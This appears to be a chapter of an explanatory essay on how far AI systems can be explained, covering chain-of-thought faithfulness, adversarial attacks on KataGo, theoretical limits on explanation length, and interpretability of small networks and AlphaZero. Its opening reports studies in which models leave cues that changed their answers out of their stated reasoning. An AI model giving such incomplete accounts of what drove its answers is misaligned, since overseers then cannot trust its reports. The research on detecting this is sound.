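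A reader who sees only a model's final answer learns far less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to classify 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the cue in neither, so about two-thirds of the answers omitted the cue.

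A model's written reasoning can leave out a cue without the rest of it being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests that flag reasoning for omitting a cue confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. By other measures, more than half of the flagged reasoning was faithful in some models. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the share that mentioned the cue to as much as 90% in some settings. A cue can also affect the answer through the written steps without appearing in them, by making the model slightly more likely to favour one answer at each step. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to look for this by regenerating the reasoning from different points and seeing where the likely answer shifts.

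Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue doesn't by itself prove the written steps played no part in the answer. But the omission still makes the model harder to predict, because even if every written step is accurate, the answer will change when the professor's opinion is removed.

Written reasoning is probably more faithful on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research showing that it tends to be faithful when a model needs to write the steps down to solve the problem, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A multiple-choice question with the answer supplied requires little working out, so the tests with cues may understate how faithful written reasoning is on a long calculation.

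One result suggests the opposite for superhuman models. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, models may be least likely to mention the cues that make them good at a task. However, the study covered only one model, and a supplied hint differs from a regularity the model has learned.

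### Go programs and encircled groups

The best Go programs don't give reasons for their moves, so people have had to explain their play themselves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Players describe positions in terms of liberties and of groups that are alive (safe from capture) or dead, so it was natural to assume that a program able to beat every professional had learned the same concepts.

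In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any person. When KataGo was given 10 million steps of search per move, which took over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it did not win by playing Go well.

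The attacker builds a small live group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the attacker captures the ring, often until the last move.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People used similar attacks to beat several other leading programs. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

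The human account failed along with the program. One Go player wrote in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* of having been "utterly certain" that such programs had robustly learned concepts like liberties and live groups. Like all-or-nothing attention, this account described a cleaner rule than the one the network followed, and it worked well on almost every position in normal play.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested a more precise account in the comments on that post. KataGo's network passed information only between neighbouring points at each layer. It could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones, which works if the group branches like a tree. In a large ring, the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might seem to have twelve. Wu noted that editing a position to break the ring usually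 led KataGo to judge it correctly, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Large vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training did little to push the network toward a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea.

### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a network that can connect distant points on the board directly.

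| Program | Win rate of an attacker trained against it | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker of the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps. But every attack in the table exploited a ring. To a person, the new rings were only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to defend.

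The vision transformer's defeat counts against part of Wu's account, because that network doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The shortage of examples remains a good explanation. KataGo's developer added, in a comment on the LessWrong post of *Beyond the Board*, that there are an enormous number of kinds of fights over rings, which differ in things like the ring's size and the state of the group inside it. Learning to handle some kinds evidently doesn't teach the network to handle the rest.

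In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a partial repair in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They alternated layers that process neighbouring points with layers that connect the whole board. This lowered their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%, calculated from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided. KataGo also learned to resist the original attacker but then lost to new ones, so success against a fixed set of games is weak evidence of a lasting repair. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, after all these tests, so the win rates in the table may not apply to them.

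KataGo is still far stronger than people in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start in each game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

A better account of the 2022 network would have said that it judges the safety of groups well, except when a group forms a large ring. Readers could easily have understood this extra clause, but it was missing because nobody knew about the exception. Even that account would not have covered the "gift" attack that Tseng and colleagues also found, which involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker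 won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 search steps per move. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of the rule applied.

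## How short a faithful explanation can be

Nobody knows how many more exceptions an exact account of the 2022 Go network would have to include. Mathematicians don't need to find every exception to ask how long an exact explanation must be. They usually use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function.

The digits 01 repeated a million times make a string two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, since a program can begin with a translator from one language to another, which adds the same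 number of bits whatever the string. No method can calculate the length of the shortest program, called the Kolmogorov complexity, for every string, but any program that prints the string sets an upper limit on it.

A neural network's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function it computes, not on its number of weights. Suppose we added 16 inputs to the four-input model from the first section, and none of them affected its output. A table of its outputs would grow from 16 rows to more than a million, but its rule would stay the same length.

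A short program can still be useless as an explanation. Some game-playing networks learn only by playing against themselves. Rerunning the training with the same rules, code and starting random numbers would produce the same weights, provided the computers did their arithmetic in the same order. The rules, code and starting numbers therefore describe the network completely and are much shorter than its weights, but a reader couldn't learn from them why the network ranks one move above another. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take into account how long a program runs, and no reader can repeat months of computation in their head. A network whose Kolmogorov complexity is too low to rule out a short exact explanation may therefore still lack a readable one.

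### The least error at each size

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f. For any size k, in bits, Rao defines the least attainable error as

ε(k) = the smallest error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k,

where K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g. The error can be the average disagreement over the inputs the model meets, or the largest disagreement on any possible input. Allowing longer explanations can never raise ε(k), because all the shorter ones remain available.

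Rao's central theorem is that the output of any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from the model's on at least one input. The proof is that if the explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It is weaker than it sounds because the explanation might be wrong on only one input in a trillion. It also compares the explanation with the model's shortest program rather than with its weights, so an explanation a million times smaller than the network could still be exact.

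Rao also argues that longer explanations bring diminishing returns, with each extra bit beyond some size reducing the error by no more than the bit before. This is true of every model with a finite description, but only because the error eventually reaches zero and stays there. It may not hold for explanations short enough to read. In the four-input model, for example, mentioning B and C doesn't reduce the error until the explanation also mentions D.

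Some functions have no short explanation that is even roughly right. Suppose a coin toss decides a model's answer for every combination of 30 yes/no inputs, so that a table of its answers takes about a billion bits. The counting argument in Rao's proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length, or some 190 million bits, would almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao claims the same for any explanation more than about 30 bits shorter than the table, but that can't be right, because an explanation could copy all but a million rows and be wrong on at most 0.1% of combinations. But a network that does well on inputs it never saw in training can't be computing anything this random.

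### Inputs that never occur

Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero. This holds if every possible input can occur, but not otherwise. Suppose the four-input model never receives an input in which B and C are yes and D is no. Then "The output is A" is simpler than the exact rule and has an average error of zero.

Rao's proof by contradiction fails for such cases. Rao rebuilds the full model from the simpler one by adding corrections for the inputs that never occur, and claims that the result would be shorter than the model's shortest description, which is impossible. But the corrections can take up as much space as the simplification saved, so the result need not be shorter.

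The gap in the proof matters in practice because real inputs are only a small part of all possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and no camera produces them. An explanation that is exact on real photographs could therefore be much shorter than one that is exact on every arrangement of pixels. It would stay exact only as long as the kind of input stayed the same, and an opponent can search for unusual inputs, as the attackers of KataGo did.

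### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Many models are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the input can't change the output very much. Rao considers functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One can always explain such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one output for each. To keep every error below δ, each input needs at least L√d/(2δ) divisions. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the list grows as follows:

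| Number of inputs | Divisions of each input | Cells to list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 15 | about 38 billion |
| 16 | 20 | about 655 billion billion |

Rao concludes that the complexity of explaining smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the table shows only the length of one kind of explanation. The average of nine inputs is a smooth function too, and "take the average" explains it exactly. Rao also derives a lower bound that is supposed to confirm the exponential growth, but it implies only that the explanation must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For nine inputs and the same tolerance, the bound is about 30 bits, ignoring a constant.

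For the hardest smooth functions, however, the length of a faithful explanation does grow exponentially. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of the 38 billion cells of a surface has a small bump or a small dent. Any explanation accurate enough to tell the bumps from the dents has to include the result of every toss. Whether a trained network is more like this surface or more like an average is an empirical question.

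One reason for optimism, Rao argues, is that real data often vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. Photographs of one face, for example, contain millions of pixels but differ mainly in angle, lighting and expression. If a model takes 1,000 numbers as input but the real inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the 10th power instead of the 1,000th.

Local explanations can be much shorter. Suppose a credit score changes by at most 2 points for each unit of distance between applicants, and an error of 10 points is acceptable. Within 5 units of an applicant who scores 640, the explanation "the score is about 640" is accurate enough, however many inputs the model has. Rao claims that local explanations stay nearly this short in larger neighbourhoods, because a program can work out which cell an input falls in and return the right value without listing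 all the cells. But the program has to store or compute those values, so the argument works only for small neighbourhoods. The short explanation also tells the applicant very little, because it guarantees that similar people get similar scores but gives no reason for any of those scores.

Rao concludes from these theorems that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error. The underlying theorem counts even one wrong output as an error, so it rules out legally requiring perfect explanations, but not requiring explanations that are wrong once in a million cases. Rao more usefully advises regulators to state what kind of explanation they want, for which purpose and inputs, and how much error they will accept, with stricter limits where the risk is higher.

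### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao's theorems leave out how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include it, and prove that the following four conditions can't all hold:

- the model works in a complex environment;
- it performs well there;
- people can read its explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Complete faithfulness here requires that a fixed program be able to use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in for readability, because an extremely long explanation is certainly unreadable, though a short one may be too.

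The result rests on an inequality that holds for every input x and every answer y:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where:

- Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y, so −log₂ Q(y|x) is its "surprise" at that answer, in bits, and a good model has a low surprise at correct answers;
- |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x, and L is the number of bits per character, so L|e| is the explanation's length in bits;
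- 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends;
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x;
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the answer.

The inequality holds because an explanation and a short code together are enough to reconstruct the answer. All the possible answers can be laid end to end along a line of length 1, each taking up a stretch equal to its probability. The code identifies an answer by giving a point inside its stretch, which takes only a few more bits than the model's surprise. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probabilities, draw the line and look up the point. The explanation, the code and some fixed instructions therefore form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

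Suppose the correct answer is a particular list of about 600 random digits, which carries some 2,000 bits of information that no program can compress. The model has memorised 450 of the digits and guesses the rest, so its surprise is about 500 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation must satisfy

L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ 2,000 − 500 = 1,500.

The logarithmic term is about 21 bits, so the explanation needs about 1,480 bits, or about 211 characters at 7 bits each. This is roughly the information in the 450 memorised digits, which a complete explanation has to contain because they affect what the model does. If the model had guessed every digit, its surprise would be 2,000 bits and the inequality would set no minimum length for the explanation.

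The example also shows why Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of individual answers instead of the environment's randomness, or entropy. A model's average surprise is never below the entropy, so if entropy were on the right-hand side, the inequality would hold however short the explanation was.

### How much the inequality rules out

The bound is weaker than the headline suggests, because it can't be much larger than the length of the output. A program can always print an answer stored in it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a small constant. A yes/no decision takes one bit, and a move in Go takes fewer than nine. For models with such short outputs, the inequality barely limits how short an explanation can be. For a model that produces images or long documents, the minimum length could be large, but it is still at most about the size of one output, which may be tiny compared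 with the model.

Suzuki and Wang point out that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest local one. Treating thousands of questions as one long input and their answers as one long output would give a stronger bound, since a single explanation would then have to cover all of them. Even this bound might be low for a Go network that learned by self-play, because a short program could in principle recreate the network and all its moves.

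The constant can weaken the bound further, because it is negative and its size grows with the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If the explanation is computer code, the interpreter can be small. A program that understood ordinary English, with a reader's background knowledge, might need billions of bits. The inequality would then impose no constraint for answers of ordinary length. This fits the evidence on chunks, since an explanation can be shorter when its reader already knows more.

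Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they cover only complete faithfulness, with no bound for explanations that are slightly wrong, and that they ignore computing time. Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, so they only hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the four conditions to conflict. In support, they note that programs generated text poorly before large language models.

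They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. This is sensible, but the inequality doesn't show how incomplete explanations have to be. An explanation that gets every probability right to ten decimal places but not to eleven would fail their definition, even though the error would matter to hardly anyone.

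### A network whose method fits in a few lines

These bounds leave a wide gap, since they may require only a few hundred characters for a network whose weights take up billions of bits. To find out where in this gap the shortest good explanation lies, researchers have to examine how a network works internally, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues did in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37.

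Their main network had one layer and about 226,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right as well. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

1. Place the two numbers, a and b, on a circle at the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
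2. Use the standard trigonometric identities to find the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct.
4. Do this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, add up the results, and choose the c with the highest total.

A single value of k would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong one, which scores 0.998. Different wrong answers score close to 1 for different values of k, so adding the scores across values of k makes the correct answer stand out.

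The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing the five frequencies (the values of k) made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula lowered its already tiny test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the explanation performs slightly better than the network. The remaining 5% of the variation doesn't help with addition, but it is part of the network's behaviour, so the explanation is not completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense.

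"It adds the numbers modulo 113" would be an even shorter explanation and would match nearly all the answers. This network's function clearly has a far shorter description than its weights. The four steps are longer because they also describe how the network gets its answers. That description was still incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues showed the inputs and outputs of the network's main layer of neurons but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

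### Variants of the method

Some networks add differently. Zhong and colleagues (2023) called the method above the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, so the network then doubles that angle. If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and gives almost no direction, so that frequency contributes little to the answer. Training settings affected which method a network learned, and some networks used both.

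*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the main layer of the pizza networks. Each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of the rectangles approximates the total area, which is proportional to the cosine needed for the answer. The layer has 512 neurons, but a reader needs only one description, with blanks for each neuron's frequency and angle. The neurons form the kind of family that Olah hoped to find in larger networks. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 150 other networks. They also found that the networks use extra frequencies, at twice the main ones, to compensate when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle.

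McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract method. The method resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of likely numbers, and the network chooses the number that best fits all the sets. The researchers predict that the number of groups needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Experiments on networks with one to four layers supported their account. This account covers more networks than the clock or the pizza does, but it leaves out how any particular network works out its sets.

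*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a comparably short explanation of how networks do modular multiplication. They use discrete logarithms to turn it into addition, and only a few frequencies matter when the networks are analysed in terms suited to multiplication. According to the paper, researchers had earlier used terms suited to addition, which made the networks appear to use every frequency, so they seemed to have no short explanation.

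For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6 can be done by adding their positions in this list, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number in position 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

The explanation of the modular arithmetic network became much shorter once researchers described its calculation in the right terms, though the calculation itself had not changed. Failing to find a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for a network that may use concepts people don't have. But modular arithmetic is a favourable case because mathematicians already knew the exact rule and the concepts behind it, whereas nobody has an exact rule for translating a poem or choosing a move in Go.

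### Turning explanations into proofs

Nanda and colleagues could check their account against all 12,769 pairs, but most networks have far too many possible inputs for that. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy across all inputs, without running the network on each one.

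One study examined 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the number that gets the most. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

Each proof consists of a calculation on a network's weights and an argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The calculation uses the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

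| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to check far fewer sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

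The calculation in the second row uses the fact that if one of these one-layer networks is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

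All four rows describe the same networks, so the falling guarantee reflects how much the explanation leaves unexplained, not worse performance. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. A lucky choice of examples can't inflate the result, as it can with the scores for feature labels.

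Counting operations also avoids a weakness of Kolmogorov complexity. "Run the network on every sequence" is a very short program, but it explains nothing and takes 141 trillion operations, which makes it the longest proof by Gross and colleagues' measure. Still, a proof with two million operations needs a computer, and a person reads only the explanation it is based on. A guarantee of 95.3%, like an agreement rate, doesn't show where the errors are.

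These networks had only one layer and lacked the separate layer of neurons found in the modular addition networks. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to that kind of layer. They used their account of the rectangles to put an upper limit on how far the layer's output could stray from the correct curve, without running every pair of numbers through it. The number of steps this took grew only in proportion to the number of weights.

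Small errors that build up may be a harder obstacle. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten their proofs by simplifying several connected parts of the network separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, and they had to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, a deep network could be reliable even if no short proof of its reliability exists. They suggest that future work might estimate the typical error instead of the worst possible one, but this would give up the guarantee for rare inputs, such as the rings that defeated KataGo.

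## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Researchers can't compare a chess or Go program's method with an exact rule, as they could with modular addition. But people have studied both games for centuries, named most of what they know about them, and recorded millions of games in databases. If superhuman programs use concepts that people don't have, chess and Go are good places to look for them.

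### A conjecture about stronger models

Chris Olah suspected that as networks become more capable, they get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that another researcher wrote after long discussions with him. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are hard to understand because they are too small to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. As models get stronger still, up to about human level, their concepts become sharper and closer to human ones, so the models become easier to understand. Beyond that level, Olah expected the concepts to stay sharp but become alien, making the models harder to understand again.

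The middle of this curve was based on image models, where Olah had found the classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The post's writer suspected that the final decline would come from the limits of people interpreting networks unaided, and that AI assistants might help people avoid it.

In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Neel Nanda doubted that the curve applies to language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. Olah replied that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously, since it was meant to convey a vague intuition in a talk in about 2017. He still thought that some image models had become harder to understand and then easier, but listed other possible reasons. The weaker models may have overfitted their training data or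 had more superposition, or the pattern may be specific to images. Another reader suggested measuring the total amount of a model's ability that people understand. By that measure, a one-layer transformer scores low even if someone understands all of it, because it can do so little.

These doubts mostly concern the first decline and the recovery. To test the second decline, researchers need models that outperform people.

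### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. For a given position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the game's expected result. A search procedure uses the network to explore many lines of play before AlphaZero chooses a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to predict the value of a concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The researchers fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on others. They took some concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves.

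Many of the probes worked well on the trained network and badly on the untrained one, so AlphaZero had acquired information about these concepts by itself. The researchers also predicted the network's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side. The relative values this gave for a pawn, a knight, a bishop, a rook and a queen converged during training on those in chess books.

Other results look more like Olah's second decline. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations first became better and then worse at predicting Stockfish's score for threats. The score for material (the total value of the pieces) also became harder to predict from later layers. Human concepts mostly appeared in the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that needs no list of concepts, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns it found in later layers.

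A poor match with Stockfish's formula can still have a cause that any chess player would understand. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture the black queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, but AlphaZero's network apparently looks ahead a little by itself.

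In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes for six concepts, including control of the centre, reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the later layers develop alien representations. But the network has to end by choosing a move, so accuracy may fall because the later layers drop information the network has already used.

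The researchers also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The probes' accuracy at detecting knights on secure advanced squares fell from 84% to 72%, and the researchers attributed the drop to patterns the network had memorised. The probes had also been fitted on ordinary chess, so they may have caused some of the drop.

Some of what a network learns may also be an accident of its training. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero networks that started from different random weights. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a probability almost as high. A concept found in one network may therefore reflect that network's particular training more than it reflects chess.

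### Separating chosen moves from rejected ones

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations and used AlphaZero's choices to find it. During its search, AlphaZero follows one line of play and rejects others. If it chose that line because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present in the chosen positions than in the rejected ones.

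For each concept, the researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

where:

- zₜ⁺ is the network's activations in one layer after t moves of the chosen line;
- zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line;
- v · z multiplies two lists in the same way as q · k in the formula for attention;
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and minimising it makes most of them zero;
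- T is the length of the line.

The chosen line has to outscore the rejected line by some margin, or an all-zero v would satisfy the conditions. Suppose a layer has three activations and the margin is 2. The chosen line gives (5, 1, 2) at the first step and (6, 2, 4) at the second, while the rejected line gives (3, 1, 3) and then (4, 3, 4). The solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line at 5 and then 6, and the rejected line at 3 and then 4. The concept is whatever the first activation stands for. With thousands of activations and only one rejected line, many irrelevant differences could separate it from the chosen line, so Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones. They also reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero was trying to prevent.

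They concentrated on difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing ones where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the candidates this procedure produces are already familiar to people or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. A concept counted as useful if this training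 improved the earlier version faster than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

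novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed if the result was positive for every k they tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, the first filter would leave 24 and the second about 17.

A separate measurement gave some reason to expect new concepts. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves did not vary more, so the extra directions came from the network's processing, though they do not necessarily correspond to concepts.

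The novelty filter compares AlphaZero with what people play, which differs from what they know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), the 2023 version of the research, notes that people often choose safer or simpler moves because they have limited time and energy, or complicate a position in the hope that an opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero doesn't choose moves for these reasons. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it in tournaments, and the filter would count it as new.

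### Testing the concepts on grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players, who all held or had held world championship titles. Each player first solved puzzles, usually four for each of three or four concepts. The player then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

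| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In this simulation test, with AlphaZero as the model, results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second round was not systematically easier.

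One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned shows how subtle the ideas were. In a practice puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

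Another player seems not to have learned a concept that involved giving up material for space. This player had found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but rejected the right move in a later one because Black could keep an extra pawn. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their usual strategies more.

Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from chance) of 0.12. If we treat the 13 concepts as independent, the variation in the results implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

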